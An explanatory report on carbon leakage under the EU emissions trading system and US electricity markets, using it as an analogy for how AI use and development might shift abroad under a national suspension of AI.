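# Carbon leakage, border carbon charges and what they imply for a national suspension of AI

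## What leakage is, in carbon policy and in an AI suspension

Carbon leakage is a rise in greenhouse gas emissions outside a country or region caused by climate policy inside it. If the European Union makes its steelworks pay for the carbon dioxide they emit, and builders then order their steel from countries where steelworks pay nothing, some of the emissions move to those countries. Economists have forecast and measured this effect for more than two decades. Since January 2026, the EU has charged importers for the carbon emitted in making certain goods, to prevent leakage.

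Other restrictions can also cause leakage. If a government ordered the artificial intelligence (AI) companies in its territory to stop, their customers might turn to foreign companies and their research might move abroad. A tariff, an access fee or a ban on foreign AI might prevent some of this, as the EU hopes its border charge will keep steelmaking from moving abroad.

### How a carbon price arises, and why production may move

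The EU Emissions Trading System (EU ETS), which began in 2005, is a "cap-and-trade" system. The EU caps the total emissions of the plants and operators in the system and issues permits, called allowances, up to that limit. Each allowance gives the right to emit one tonne of carbon dioxide, or the equivalent amount of another greenhouse gas. According to the European Commission, companies buy allowances at auction, receive some for free and trade them with each other. Every year they must report their emissions and surrender an allowance for each tonne, or face heavy fines. The cap is also lowered each year.

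Allowances have a price because they are scarce. Suppose one company can avoid a tonne of emissions for €30 and another only for €120. At any price in between, the first company gains by making the cut and selling its spare allowance, and the second gains by buying it. Total emissions stay under the cap, and the cheaper cut gets made. In the pilot phase, the EU issued more allowances than companies needed, so the price fell to zero in 2007. In 2026, up to the end of August, the benchmark contract averaged €78.27 a tonne, according to the energy magazine RiEnergia.

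The EU's emissions trading system has covered power stations and energy-intensive industry from the start, aviation since 2012 and shipping since 2024. These sectors produce around 35% of the EU's emissions, according to the International Carbon Action Partnership's profile *EU Emissions Trading System (EU ETS)*. Their emissions have fallen by more than half since 2005, and carbon taxes and trading systems now cover almost 30% of emissions worldwide, according to the European Commission's *The EU Emissions Trading System (EU ETS)*. The other 70% or so carry no such price. Moore (2026), in *Policy Design Issues for Border Carbon Adjustments*, attributes the risk of leakage to this unevenness, because activity that causes emissions may move from a country that prices them to a neighbour that does not.

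A steel mill with a blast furnace emits roughly two tonnes of carbon dioxide for each tonne of steel. At €78.27 an allowance, the carbon cost is about €157 per tonne of steel. A rival outside the EU doesn't pay it. The mill can raise its price and lose orders, or hold its price and earn less, in which case its owners will be less willing to reline the furnace. The EU gives industries in this position free allowances, chiefly to spare them that choice.

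### The leakage rate

The usual measure is a simple ratio, which the IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007), from the United Nations' climate science panel, states for carbon dioxide:

L = (increase in emissions abroad) / (reduction in emissions at home)

If a policy cuts home emissions by 100 tonnes and foreign emissions rise by 20 tonnes as a result, L is 20/100, or 20%, and global emissions fall by 80 tonnes. More generally, the net cut is the home reduction multiplied by (1 − L), as the table shows for a home reduction of 100 tonnes.

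| Change in emissions abroad (tonnes) | Leakage rate | Change in world emissions (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | −10% | −110 |
| 0 | 0% | −100 |
| +20 | 20% | −80 |
| +95 | 95% | −5 |
| +100 | 100% | 0 |
| +130 | 130% | +30 |

At a leakage rate of 0%, world emissions fall by the full domestic reduction. Above 100%, the policy raises world emissions, which can happen when production moves to dirtier plants. Below 0%, foreign emissions fall too, so world emissions fall by more than the domestic reduction.

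In practice, most of the argument is about leakage rates between 0 and 100%, which offset only part of a cut. *Leakage in Climate Policy Discourse*, a brief from the American research institute Resources for the Future, works through the same 100-tonne cut. If 95 tonnes reappear abroad, few politicians will want the policy, although the atmosphere is still slightly better off. If 20 or 30 tonnes reappear, the policy is considerably less efficient but still achieves most of the cut. The brief warns that debating only whether any leakage occurs can defeat a policy of this second kind.

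The leakage rate measures emissions, which may fall when production moves abroad. Suppose a home plant that emitted 100 tonnes closes, and a foreign plant with cleaner equipment takes over all of its output, emitting 60 tonnes to produce it. The leakage rate is 60%, although the home country has lost all of the production. Politicians worried about jobs and politicians worried about the climate may therefore mean different things by "leakage" when they discuss the same closure. Resources for the Future notes that confusing the two meanings lets governments defend protection for local industry on environmental grounds.

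The ratio also counts only changes that the policy caused. If foreign steel output grows because foreign cities are growing, the resulting emissions are not leakage. To find L, a researcher has to estimate what emissions at home and abroad would have been without the policy, which nobody can observe. Model-based forecasts and after-the-fact measurements estimate this differently, which is one reason their results differ so much.

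### The channels

*Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems* (Chen, Di Gregorio and Paavola, 2026), a review of 64 studies, identifies five channels through which emissions can shift. Most people think of the competitiveness channel, which the German Environment Agency, Umweltbundesamt (2018), divides into production leakage and investment leakage. In production leakage, existing foreign plants take sales from existing home plants, as in the steel example. In investment leakage, companies build new capacity abroad instead of at home. The old mill may run for another twenty years while the company builds its next one elsewhere. Sales can shift within months, but investment leakage appears slowly and is hard to reverse.

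According to studies the IPCC surveyed, transport costs, local market conditions, differences between products and buyers' incomplete information limit this channel by favouring nearby producers. Cement, for example, is heavy and cheap, so hauling it a long way can cost more than avoiding the carbon price saves.

Leakage also occurs through a second channel, fuel prices, even if no factory moves. When a large region burns less coal, oil and gas, world demand falls and lowers the price, so buyers elsewhere burn more. How much more depends on how strongly they respond to price and on how far producers cut output when the price falls. In some of the models in the IPCC's survey, this channel causes more leakage than the movement of industry. Leakage can also occur over time, an effect known as the green paradox. Owners of oil and gas fields who expect strict climate policy later may pump faster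 now, while they still have buyers.

Technology has the opposite effect. A carbon price rewards companies for finding cleaner ways to produce, and those methods can spread to places with no carbon price through equipment sales, imitation or a company's own foreign plants. Leakage through this channel is negative. Chen and colleagues cite Japan, where companies in the Tokyo and Saitama trading systems also cut emissions at sites the systems did not cover. Whether a policy's total leakage rate is positive or negative depends on the size of this effect relative to the others.

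The last two channels get less attention. One is that carbon pricing changes people's real incomes and what they choose to buy. Researchers disagree on whether this raises or lowers emissions elsewhere. The other is leakage within a country, which Chen and colleagues call internal leakage. If a system covers only plants above a certain size, production can shift to smaller plants in the same industry, and those may well be dirtier.

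A border carbon adjustment directly addresses the competitiveness channel. Moore describes its aim as equalising the carbon price that foreign and domestic producers pay. The government charges importers for the carbon released in making a good, at the home carbon price minus any carbon price the producer has already paid abroad. If the foreign mill in the steel example also emits two tonnes per tonne of steel and has paid no carbon price, the charge on its steel is the same €157. This evens out competition only in the home market. In other markets the home mill still pays a carbon cost that its rivals don't, so a full adjustment adds an export rebate, which refunds the carbon cost of exported goods. Many schemes omit the rebate, including the EU's Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM), which applies only to imports.

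### What could leak from an AI suspension

An AI suspension is a government order that providers in its territory stop offering or developing a defined class of AI systems. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) distinguishes restrictions on training, the computation that creates a model, from restrictions on post-training, which adapts a finished model, and on inference, which runs a model to answer requests. A limit on training does little about dangerous systems that already exist. The paper argues that a government would have to restrict inference to deal with those.

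Something close to a suspension has already happened. On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered the AI company Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its most capable models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone for two and a half weeks. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) opens with this episode and studies who may halt AI systems and how. Perez worries, among other things, that many actors share control over AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves), so stopping an activity at one point may leave it running at another. When that other point is abroad, the result is suspension leakage, meaning AI use or development that moves to foreign providers because of the suspension.

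Use and development need separate measures, because a policy can reach one and miss the other. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) describes this problem for a tax on tokens, the small units of text by which companies meter and price AI use. The tax falls on the customers of finished models and on firms that build products from them, but it misses most of the work of developing the models.

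For use, the matching rate is:

L(use) = (increase in home customers' use of foreign AI) / (reduction in their use of suspended home AI)

Suppose customers in the country send 100 billion tokens a day through the systems that the government suspends. The suspension cuts this to zero, and the same customers start sending an extra 30 billion tokens a day to foreign providers, so the leakage rate is 30%. Customers do the work behind the other 70 billion tokens themselves, give it up, or move it to domestic systems that the suspension doesn't cover. This last shift is the AI counterpart of internal leakage.

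Anyone can download and run the parameters of an open-weight model. A company at home might therefore run a foreign one on its own computers, so that no request crosses the border. It makes sense to count this use in the numerator of the leakage rate, since the company has still replaced a suspended home system with a foreign one. Tokens are an imperfect unit for this rate. If the foreign model is worse and needs twice as many tokens for the same job, the rate could pass 100% even though customers get less done than before.

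For development, the rate is:

L(development) = (increase in AI development abroad) / (reduction in AI development at home)

The most convenient unit is the computing power used in training, though staff and investment can also move and a full account would track them separately. If home companies cancel 100 units of training computation and foreign sites carry out 40 units more than they otherwise would have, the leakage rate is 40%. The two AI rates cannot be added because one is in tokens and the other in computation. Neither rate measures danger, because the harm from a token or a training run, unlike that from a tonne of carbon dioxide, may depend on where it comes from.

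AI development could move by several routes. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) warns that if only one country imposes obligations on companies that rent out computing power, those companies and their customers may move to places with lighter rules. OpenAI has made a similar argument about regulation in general, telling the British government that companies decide strategically where to train their models. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) reports this argument, along with industry talk of founders leaving for the United States or Dubai, but is sceptical and calls the idea of China as a lawless refuge for developers largely a myth. Leakage also occurs under hardware controls. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites research on how developers cut off from advanced chips try to get round the controls by smuggling, using chips the rules do not cover, or renting computing power over the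 internet. It expects more of this activity to stay visible where governments offer a monitored and subsidised alternative.

The rate would be harder to measure than to define. *The Closing Window* (2026) points out that the number of AI chips in smaller countries is already growing fast, so a plain comparison of foreign computing before and after a suspension would count growth that would have happened anyway as leakage. The same paper describes progress in distributed training, which splits one large training run across many small sites. Governments do not track such sites, so the count would miss any development that moved there.

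Development leakage could also be negative, because foreign developers learn from the leading companies' research and some of them might slow down if it stopped. *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* argues that a lasting, well-enforced global pause that also covered some computing hardware would significantly reduce the risk of catastrophe. It describes the effects of pausing large training runs only in the West, while production of new hardware continued, as more ambiguous.

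## The EU carbon market: leakage forecast and leakage found

In 2008 the EU was deciding how its emissions trading system would work from 2013 to 2020. Industry had so far received most of its allowances free. Under the Commission's proposal, companies would buy 20% of them at auction in 2013 and 100% by 2020. Cement is cheap, but making it emits a lot of carbon dioxide, and cement makers predicted that much of their industry would leave the EU.

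### The warnings of 2008

The most severe forecast came from Jean-Marie Chandelle, chief executive of the European cement association Cembureau. According to KHL's *Cembureau concerns over carbon trading plans* (2008), he expected full auctioning of emission allowances at €35 a tonne to end EU production of clinker, the kiln-baked material that plants grind into cement. He expected the EU to lose 40,000 direct jobs and €4.2 billion of value added a year as a result.

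National associations made similar calculations. The British Cement Association told a House of Lords committee in June 2008 that auctioning would cost British producers about €1.9 billion between 2013 and 2020, plus €0.5 billion in higher electricity costs. It argued that producers could pass very little of this on to customers because British ports made importing easy. One member, Lafarge, had already put €1 billion of European investment on hold. By November the association was predicting more than 6,000 job losses. CemNet's *UK cement firms in CO2 pricing fears* (2008) reported that Boston Consulting Group research supported the association, since imported cement would become cheaper than British.

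McKinsey estimated for the cement industry that imports would replace at least half of German clinker production, according to CPI Worldwide's *Cement industry faces extinction if CO2 certificates are auctioned off*. HeidelbergCement, which had 36 plants in the EU, put its worst case at €920 million a year in Construction Briefing's *Heidelberg attacks EU carbon trading plans* (2008). The UK Parliament's *Select Committee on European Union Thirty-Third Report* records that Brunner Mond, a soda ash maker, expected permits to raise its production costs by 13%.

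These companies were lobbying for free allowances, and they got them. By the end of 2009 the EU had classified 60% of industrial sectors, which produced 95% of industrial emissions, as exposed to leakage (CE Delft, 2021). Cement and other sectors qualified if they would face high carbon costs or if they traded heavily with the rest of the world. Allowances also became cheap, at about €3 in 2013, according to *Trade Flows, Carbon Leakage, and the EU Emissions Trading System* (Kuusi and Wang, 2022). The campaign group Sandbag (2017) cites an estimate that cement companies made €4.7 billion from surplus allowances between 2008 and 2014.

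European cement making survived the decade, but that doesn't refute the forecasts. Chandelle's forecast assumed full auctioning at €35, whereas cement makers never faced full auctioning and the price was far below €35 for most of the period. The episode shows that industry could win protection by predicting it would leave Europe, but we don't know whether it would have left without it.

### How free allocation works

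In the first two phases of the system, from 2005 to 2012, governments mostly gave plants allowances in line with their past emissions. Since 2013 the calculation has been roughly:

free allowances = benchmark × past output × exposure factor

The benchmark is what efficient plants emit per tonne of product. The exposure factor is 100% for sectors that the EU considers at risk of leakage and lower for the rest. Electricity generators, with some exceptions, get no free allowances.

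The steel mill from the previous section emits two tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne of steel. If the benchmark is 1.8 tonnes and the mill's output has not changed, it gets 1.8 free allowances for each tonne of steel and buys 0.2. At the 2026 price of €78.27, that costs about €16 per tonne of steel, compared with €157 if it had to buy every allowance.

The mill still has a reason to cut emissions, because it can sell any allowance it doesn't use. Colmer and co-authors found that regulated French manufacturers cut emissions by 8–12% in the second phase compared with unregulated ones, without shedding jobs (summarised in Dechezleprêtre, Gennaioli and colleagues, 2021, *Searching for carbon leaks in multinational companies*). At the time, companies were getting around 90% of allowances free.

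The same reasoning raises a doubt about free allocation as a defence against leakage. If the number of free allowances depends on past output, a mill that makes less steel this year keeps its allowances and can sell the spare ones. Making another tonne of steel therefore still costs it the full carbon price in lost allowance sales, although the fixed allocation makes its owner richer. The allocation deters relocation mainly because a plant that closes stops receiving it. From 2013, plants also lost part of their allocation if output fell below certain thresholds, and some cement makers in Spain and Greece, where construction had slumped, produced extra clinker to stay above them.

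### What the models forecast

Economists were also making forecasts, mostly with computable general equilibrium (CGE) models. These models represent the world economy as regions and industries that trade with one another. The modeller sets the model to reproduce production and trade in some past year, then adds a carbon price or an emissions cap in one region. The computer looks for new prices at which supply again equals demand in every market. Because only the policy has changed, comparing emissions before and after gives the leakage rate.

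Chen and colleagues collected 217 such estimates from 25 studies, some of which used narrower models of a single industry or of energy markets. The leakage rates ranged from −8% to 90%, with a mean of 27%. They caution that the mean is illustrative and should not be applied to any particular scheme.

They then used a regression to look for the causes of the differences. Coverage had the clearest effect, with each additional 10 percentage points of world emissions under the policy lowering the forecast leakage rate by nearly 5 points. China's participation would make a particularly large difference. In one model they cite, leakage through the competitiveness channel fell from 28% to 3% if China joined the EU's efforts. Adding a border charge or a subsidy tied to output reduced forecast leakage by about 9 points, but much of the leakage remained.

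Surprisingly, the level of the carbon price made almost no difference to the leakage rate. One reason may be that the rate is the ratio of added emissions abroad to cuts at home, and a higher price can increase both, leaving the ratio unchanged.

The type of model mattered as well. In this sample, CGE models gave leakage rates 17 percentage points lower than other models, but two earlier reviews found them higher. Chen and colleagues point out that many of the other models in their sample covered only energy or a few carbon-intensive industries, where leakage is likely to be worst. Kuusi and Wang, for example, describe a simulated US carbon tax under which leakage was 7% for the whole economy but nearly 60% for iron and steel. *Carbon Leakage under Incomplete Environmental Regulation*, from the Oxford Institute for Energy Studies, estimated leakage for European steel at 25–30% or much more,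 unless the regulated mills became substantially cleaner.

Leakage forecasts also depend heavily on the Armington elasticity, which measures how readily buyers switch between home and foreign versions of the same good. If builders treat Turkish and German steel as interchangeable, a small price difference shifts a lot of production. In individual studies, a higher elasticity leads to more leakage, although the effect does not show up reliably across the whole sample.

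### What researchers measured

Economists usually measure leakage after the fact by comparing companies or products that the carbon price covers with similar ones that it doesn't, before and after the price began. If both groups would have changed in the same way without the price, the difference between their changes is the price's effect. This method is called a difference-in-differences design.

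Chen and colleagues found 38 studies of this general kind, excluded those with a medium or high risk of bias, and pooled results where they could. Their results follow, leaving out electricity, where the evidence comes from the United States.

| Where leakage might appear | Studies pooled | Pooled effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| International trade in goods | 3 | 0.03 | −0.03 to 0.09 |
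| Emissions shifted within companies | 4 | 0.04 | −0.02 to 0.10 |
| Investment | 4 | 1.07 | 0.54 to 1.59 |

None of these effects is a leakage rate, so they can't be compared directly with the 27% from the models. The trade effect of 0.03 is a change of roughly 3% in trade flows, measured by value or by carbon content, and its interval includes zero. The investment studies use different measures, including the number of subsidiaries outside the regulated area and the value of investments there. Their pooled effect of 1.07 is clearly positive, but it can't be converted into tonnes of carbon dioxide or a share of investment. The company and investment figures also include China's pilot trading schemes, so they don't describe the EU alone.

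**Trade.** The best-known European trade study, *Does the EU ETS Cause Carbon Leakage in European Manufacturing?* (Naegele and Zaklan, 2019), found no evidence of leakage. Naegele and Zaklan calculated the carbon embodied in traded goods, including the carbon in their inputs, and tested whether industries facing higher emission costs imported more or exported less. The result held across four measures of how strict the policy was, for both net trade and trade between pairs of countries. Earlier studies of cement, steel and aluminium had reached the same conclusion.

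The study's trade data cover only 2004, 2007 and 2011, which limits what we can conclude from this result. The system had not started in 2004, and the allowance price fell to zero in 2007. 2011 is the only one of the three years with a meaningful carbon price, and companies were still getting most of their allowances free.

**Multinational companies.** A company that already has plants inside and outside Europe can move production without building anything, so leakage ought to appear there first. Dechezleprêtre and colleagues obtained emissions by region from the Carbon Disclosure Project, a non-profit that collects climate data from businesses. Their sample ran from 2007 to 2014 and had 1,122 multinationals, 261 of which owned plants in the EU system.

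Their main measure was the European share of each company's emissions:

share = European emissions / (European emissions + emissions elsewhere)

Suppose a company emits 60 tonnes in Europe and 40 elsewhere, so Europe's share is 60%. If it moves 10 tonnes abroad, the share falls to 50%. If it cuts 10 tonnes in Europe and changes nothing elsewhere, the share still falls, to about 56%, although nothing has leaked. A falling share therefore indicates possible leakage, but researchers have to look at emissions outside Europe to confirm it.

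Dechezleprêtre and colleagues found no displacement of emissions from Europe, even among companies in energy-intensive industries or with plants in countries with lax climate policy. They could rule out a leakage rate above 14%. Regulated companies also cut emissions outside Europe, for which the paper's theoretical model suggests two reasons. Cleaner methods developed for European plants may spread to a company's other plants. Higher costs in Europe may also raise the price of the company's products and reduce its sales everywhere. This fall in sales outweighs leakage if customers cut their purchases more readily than the company can shift production out of Europe.

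The study could not detect a European company losing customers to a foreign rival, because the rival's emissions would appear in another company's accounts. It also uses data from years when carbon prices were low, and concludes only that "modest differences in carbon prices between countries do not induce carbon leakage".

In Chen and colleagues' wider set of studies, companies shifted emissions from regulated firms to unregulated sister firms only under China's pilot schemes. Most of those shifts were between regions of one country, which is presumably easier than relocating abroad.

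**Investment.** Outside electricity, Chen and colleagues see the strongest evidence of leakage in investment. The European studies behind that judgement are less conclusive than the pooled effect suggests. Koch and Basse Mama followed German multinationals from 1999 to 2013 and found an average effect on foreign investment that Kuusi and Wang describe as very small and statistically insignificant. A small group of companies did invest more outside the system. They had relatively little fixed capital, which made them easier to move, and they were not in the energy-intensive industries that the policy targets, so this shift in investment probably moved few emissions.

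Borghesi and co-authors found that regulation had only a weak effect on how many new foreign subsidiaries Italian manufacturers opened, but a larger one on how much their foreign subsidiaries produced, especially in industries that trade a lot. This fits leakage better than the German pattern does. Companies with a plant abroad could expand it and run their European plant below capacity, which would barely affect a count of new subsidiaries.

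Another way to look for relocation is to check whether companies let their European plants run down. *Multinational Corporations and the EU Emissions Trading System* (aus dem Moore, Großkurth and Themann, 2017) matched regulated firms with similar unregulated ones and compared the value of their plant, machinery and other fixed assets. Between 2005 and 2012, regulation raised the value of the regulated firms' assets by 11.1% on average. The increase may reflect spending on cleaner equipment, which counts as an asset even if output stays the same.

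Multinationals that had operations outside the regulated countries, but none in the same line of business as their European firm, increased their assets by only 1.3%. Those with a foreign sister firm in the same business could have shifted production most easily, yet they were no different from the average. Relocation does not easily explain both findings, and the first group's weaker result disappeared when the researchers used broader samples.

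### Results that point to leakage

Several newer studies do find leakage. The most persuasive, *Firms' Supply Chain Adaptation to Carbon Taxes* (Coster, di Giovanni and Mejean, 2025), uses French customs records to see where manufacturers bought inputs covered by the EU system, such as steel, cement, glass and chemicals. It compares these inputs with unregulated ones from the same countries.

After the system began, French manufacturers turned increasingly to suppliers outside it. By 2019 the average importer bought 34% of its regulated inputs from outside the EU, up from 29.7%. Some of this increase came from firms finding new foreign suppliers. The probability that a firm imported a given regulated product from outside the system rose from 10.5% to 14%.

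The shift became statistically significant only in 2013, after the period that Naegele and Zaklan covered. Studies of regulated companies could also have missed it because it may have occurred among those companies' customers. An earlier column by the same economists, *Carbon leakage through firms’ supply chain adaptation*, attributes the entire shift to firms that the EU system does not regulate but that buy from industries it does. A carmaker that switches from French to Turkish steel, for example, pays no carbon price of its own, so these studies would leave it out.

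Allowances were very cheap in the first years of the shift, which counts against this interpretation. Buyers may have been preparing for higher prices later, but foreign heavy industry may also have grown more competitive during the 2010s for reasons unrelated to carbon. The comparison with unregulated inputs from the same countries removes general trends, such as China's overall growth as an exporter, but not trends specific to steel or chemicals.

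A change in import shares also differs from a leakage rate. In a simulation by Coster and colleagues, a carbon tax of €100 a tonne reduced the emissions in French manufacturers' inputs by just 0.42%, or 0.67 million tonnes, with total spending held constant. Their model covers one country's purchases, and they warn against using it to draw conclusions about world emissions.

Kuusi and Wang studied trade between 60 countries from 2000 to 2018. They used a gravity model, which predicts trade between two countries from their sizes and the distance between them, to test whether trade in regulated industries differed from the prediction. Under the EU system, the carbon intensity of imports (emissions per dollar of goods) was about 4% higher, and the value of imports was about 5% higher.

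Those estimates assumed that the system had equal and opposite effects on EU imports and exports. When Kuusi and Wang estimated the two separately, they found that the carbon intensity of exports had fallen by 6%, while that of imports had risen by only 1%, with no significant change in import values. Much of the apparent 4% therefore came from European producers becoming cleaner, which is the policy's aim. The published version, Wang and Kuusi's *Trade Flows, Carbon Leakage, and the EU Emissions Trading System* (2024), still concludes that some leakage occurred and that the carbon content of EU imports rose.

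*Benefits and costs of the ETS in the EU*, a European Central Bank working paper by Böning, Di Nino and Folger (2023), reports the most alarming result. It compares emissions in the same industries inside and outside the EU from 2000 to 2016. It estimates that the trading system made the EU's regulated emissions fall 2 to 2.5 percentage points a year faster, but that rising emissions in those industries elsewhere more than offset the decline. Taken literally, that would mean a leakage rate above 100%.

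The study's conclusion goes further than its method allows. China and other developing economies built a great deal of housing and many roads and factories in those years, and would have needed more steel and cement whatever Europe did. The study also uses foreign industries as the comparison group for estimating the EU's cuts, so it can't measure how much of those industries' growth the policy caused.

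Two further studies draw on many countries' policies, which gives them more variation. *Revisiting Carbon Leakage* (Misch and Wingender, 2021), an International Monetary Fund working paper, uses energy prices as a stand-in for carbon prices, because taxes have made energy prices differ between countries and industries much more than carbon prices do. In data for 38 countries from 2005 to 2015, a 10% rise in an industry's energy price was associated with falls of about 5% in its emissions and about 3% in the carbon embodied in its exports, while the carbon in imports hardly changed.

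This suggests that producers lose sales mainly in foreign markets, where customers are less attached to them. If so, studies that look for leakage only in imports would understate it. Misch and Wingender conclude that leakage varies with a country's size and openness to trade and could be larger than earlier estimates. But energy prices are an imperfect stand-in for carbon prices, because companies get no free allowances to soften an energy tax.

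An OECD working paper, *How different climate policies affect carbon leakage through trade*, covers 49 countries and 14 manufacturing industries from 2000 to 2020. Unlike most of the studies above, it calculates leakage rates. The median was about 3% and the average 14%, because leakage was slight in most industries and countries but severe in a few, chiefly basic metals and small open economies. The estimates cover climate policies of all kinds. Carbon taxes and trading systems led to more carbon in imports, while support for clean technology tended to make imports less carbon-intensive.

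### Why measured leakage was small

The simplest explanation is that emitting carbon cost companies very little. According to aus dem Moore and colleagues, the average allowance price in the first two phases was slightly more than €14. At that price, the steel mill in the example above would have spent €2.80 per tonne of steel on the allowances it had to buy. Many companies spent nothing on allowances. *Carbon intensity and corporate performance* (Cameron and Garrone, 2024) shows that most industrial sectors received more free allowances than they needed in the second phase, partly because the 2008 financial crisis cut production. By the start of 2013, the surplus had reached about two billion allowances. The price began to rise steeply only in 2018.

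Companies could also charge customers for allowances they had received free. A cement maker that uses an allowance gives up the money it could have made by selling it, so it will try to recover that amount in the price of cement. Where competition is weak enough, it succeeds and keeps the extra money as profit. Cameron and Garrone cite evidence that industry did this, contrary to what the British Cement Association had told the Lords.

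Passing on the carbon cost protects the producer but gives its customers a reason to buy abroad. If a European steelmaker raises its prices to cover the cost, the carmaker pays it even when the steelmaker got its allowances free. This may be why Dechezleprêtre and colleagues found no leakage among regulated multinationals while Coster and colleagues found it among their customers.

Distance and the long lives of existing plants also slow leakage. Transport costs protect inland cement makers more than coastal ones. The British Cement Association said in evidence that a cement plant takes about seven years to design and build and then runs for more than 35. An owner will usually keep a working plant open as long as its sales cover its running costs. Studies that end in 2012 or 2014 therefore cover only the beginning of any shift in where companies invest.

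Investment can move faster, however. Under China's pilot schemes, researchers detected a shift within about three years, at an average carbon price of only $5 a tonne. Many companies there could move to a Chinese province without a carbon price, and the Belt and Road programme was lowering the cost of investing abroad at the same time. The result suggests that a low carbon price does not rule out leakage, but it is weaker evidence about whether a German chemical company would leave the EU.

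### Why forecasts and measurements differ

The mean forecast of leakage is 27%, yet many studies found none, partly because the forecasts and the studies measure different things. A model estimates leakage throughout the world economy and can include the fuel-price channel. A comparison of regulated and unregulated companies misses that channel because both buy fuel at much the same world price. Even a perfect study of multinationals would therefore find less leakage than a complete model.

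The modelled policies also differ from the actual one. Modellers commonly assume that every company in an industry pays the same carbon price on all its emissions. The actual system had surplus allowances, exemptions for small plants and compensation for some electricity costs. A model of full auctioning at €35 could therefore have been accurate for that policy but a poor predictor of what happened in 2013.

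Models can also underestimate leakage. In many, capital cannot move between countries, so they leave out investment leakage. Their trade elasticities also come from past behaviour, and may not describe how buyers would respond to a large price difference if those buyers have seen only small ones.

However, failing to find an effect does not prove that there is none. Chen and colleagues pooled the three usable studies of trade, and their interval runs up to 9%. The upper limit of 14% in the study of multinationals is compatible with many forecasts, including the 2–20% that Kuusi and Wang give as the usual range for CGE models. A true leakage rate of around 10% would contradict very little of the European evidence. It would not fit the collapse that industry predicted, but those predictions were about a policy that the EU did not adopt.

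### Did free allocation prevent leakage, or was there little to prevent?

Measured leakage may have been small because free allocation kept industry in Europe, or because industry would have stayed anyway, in which case governments gave away allowances worth billions of euros unnecessarily. How much leakage to expect from a policy without such protection also depends on which explanation is right.

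The most direct test is a 2021 working paper by Ulmer, which Kuusi and Wang summarise. It compared sectors that only just qualified for free allowances in the third phase with sectors that just missed out and had to buy them. The two groups had similar trade patterns, which suggests that free allocation made little difference. But sectors near the dividing line were by definition less exposed than steel or cement, and allowances were cheap for most of that phase. The comparison therefore cannot show what a steelmaker would do if it had to buy all its allowances at €80 a tonne.

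Martin, Muûls, de Preux and Wagner interviewed managers at about 800 manufacturers in six European countries and asked how they would respond to future carbon pricing. Regulated firms were more likely than others to say that they might downsize in Europe, by up to 10%. In *Industry Compensation under Relocation Risk* (2014), the researchers calculated that the EU's allowance rules substantially overcompensated industry for this risk, and that giving the same allowances to the firms most likely to leave would have cut the expected job losses by more than half.

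So a smaller, better-targeted scheme could have given as much protection. Some protection may still have been needed, because some firms did report a risk, but part of the allowances went to the wrong firms. Chen and colleagues cite later work that similarly criticises the EU's criteria, carbon costs and trade intensity, for leaving out factors that determine whether production can move, such as transport costs.

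Managers who expect their interview answers to influence policy have a reason to exaggerate, as the cement industry perhaps did in 2008. They may also misjudge what they would do.

It looks well established that industries were overcompensated, but not that they faced no risk of leakage. The studies that found no leakage covered industries that had free allowances, a low carbon price, or both. In the French import data, leakage became detectable as the system tightened, among buyers that free allocation did not protect. No European study has covered a heavily exposed industry paying a high carbon price on all its emissions, because the EU has deliberately shielded such industries from doing so.

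All the leakage measurements described above end in 2020 or earlier. The years since 2021 should be more informative, because carbon prices have often been between €60 and €100. Research on the current phase has begun with other questions. For example, *A positive trade-off* (Hagendorn, Hattemer and Kalantzis, 2024) examines emissions and costs in manufacturing for the European Investment Bank.

Measuring leakage in this period will also be harder. Cameron and Garrone explain that the system has covered most large industrial plants since its third phase, so researchers can no longer find enough similar unregulated plants in Europe for comparison. European chemical and metal producers also cut output because energy prices jumped after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. From 2026 the EU is gradually replacing free allocation with its border charge in the sectors the charge covers,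 which changes the protection again before anyone has measured how well free allocation worked at high carbon prices.

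## Electricity in the United States: leakage over wires and California's import charge

Transport costs and differences between products may have kept many European buyers from replacing local steel and cement with imports. Electricity faces almost none of these obstacles. A megawatt-hour (MWh) from a power station in Pennsylvania is identical to one from Maryland, arrives instantly and travels over lines that already exist. Buyers don't have to look for a new supplier, because grid operators decide hour by hour which plants run, generally starting with the cheapest. Only the capacity of the lines and the number of idle plants limit how much supply can shift. In these respects AI services resemble electricity more than steel. Two American carbon markets, one without a charge on imported electricity and one with a charge, show what happens when a carbon price stops at a state line.

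### A cap with no charge at the border

The Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative (RGGI) has capped carbon dioxide emissions from power stations in north-eastern states since January 2009. Its ten founding states ranged from Maine to Maryland. It covers fossil-fuel plants with a capacity of at least 25 megawatts, according to Zhao and Lo Prete, in *An Empirical Analysis of the Effects of California's Cap-and-Trade Program*. These plants need allowances for their emissions, but none are required for power imported from outside the region.

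Suppose a coal plant in Maryland can produce a megawatt-hour for $30 and a gas plant in Pennsylvania can do it for $32. The grid operator runs the coal plant. The coal plant emits about a tonne of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, so an allowance price of $5 a tonne raises its cost to $35. The Pennsylvania plant is outside the cap and still costs $32, so the operator runs it instead.

The effect on emissions depends on which fuels the two plants burn. Gas releases a little more than half as much carbon dioxide as coal for the same energy. If the gas plant emits half a tonne per megawatt-hour, the leakage rate in this example is 50%, and total emissions fall by half a tonne. If the Pennsylvania plant burned coal, the rate would be 100%. If coal power from outside the cap replaced gas power from inside it, the rate would be 200%, and the cap would raise total emissions.

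Harrison Fell and Peter Maniloff tested what happened with a difference-in-differences design. They compared plants in and around the RGGI states with plants elsewhere, before and after the cap began, while controlling flexibly for the prices of coal and gas. Their measure was the capacity factor, which is a plant's output as a share of what it would produce running constantly at full power. An early conference version, Maniloff and Fell (2015), in *Beneficial Leakage*, gave these results:

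| Plants | Change in capacity factor (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Coal plants in RGGI states | −10 |
| Efficient gas plants in Pennsylvania | +12 |
| Efficient gas plants in Ohio | +6 |

Transmission data supported this reading. Power flows from Pennsylvania and Ohio into the RGGI region rose relative to their flows to places without a cap. In this version, a quarter to a third of the apparent emission cuts had leaked. But the outside plants were cleaner than the ones they replaced, so the shift itself lowered the two areas' combined emissions by 3–5%.

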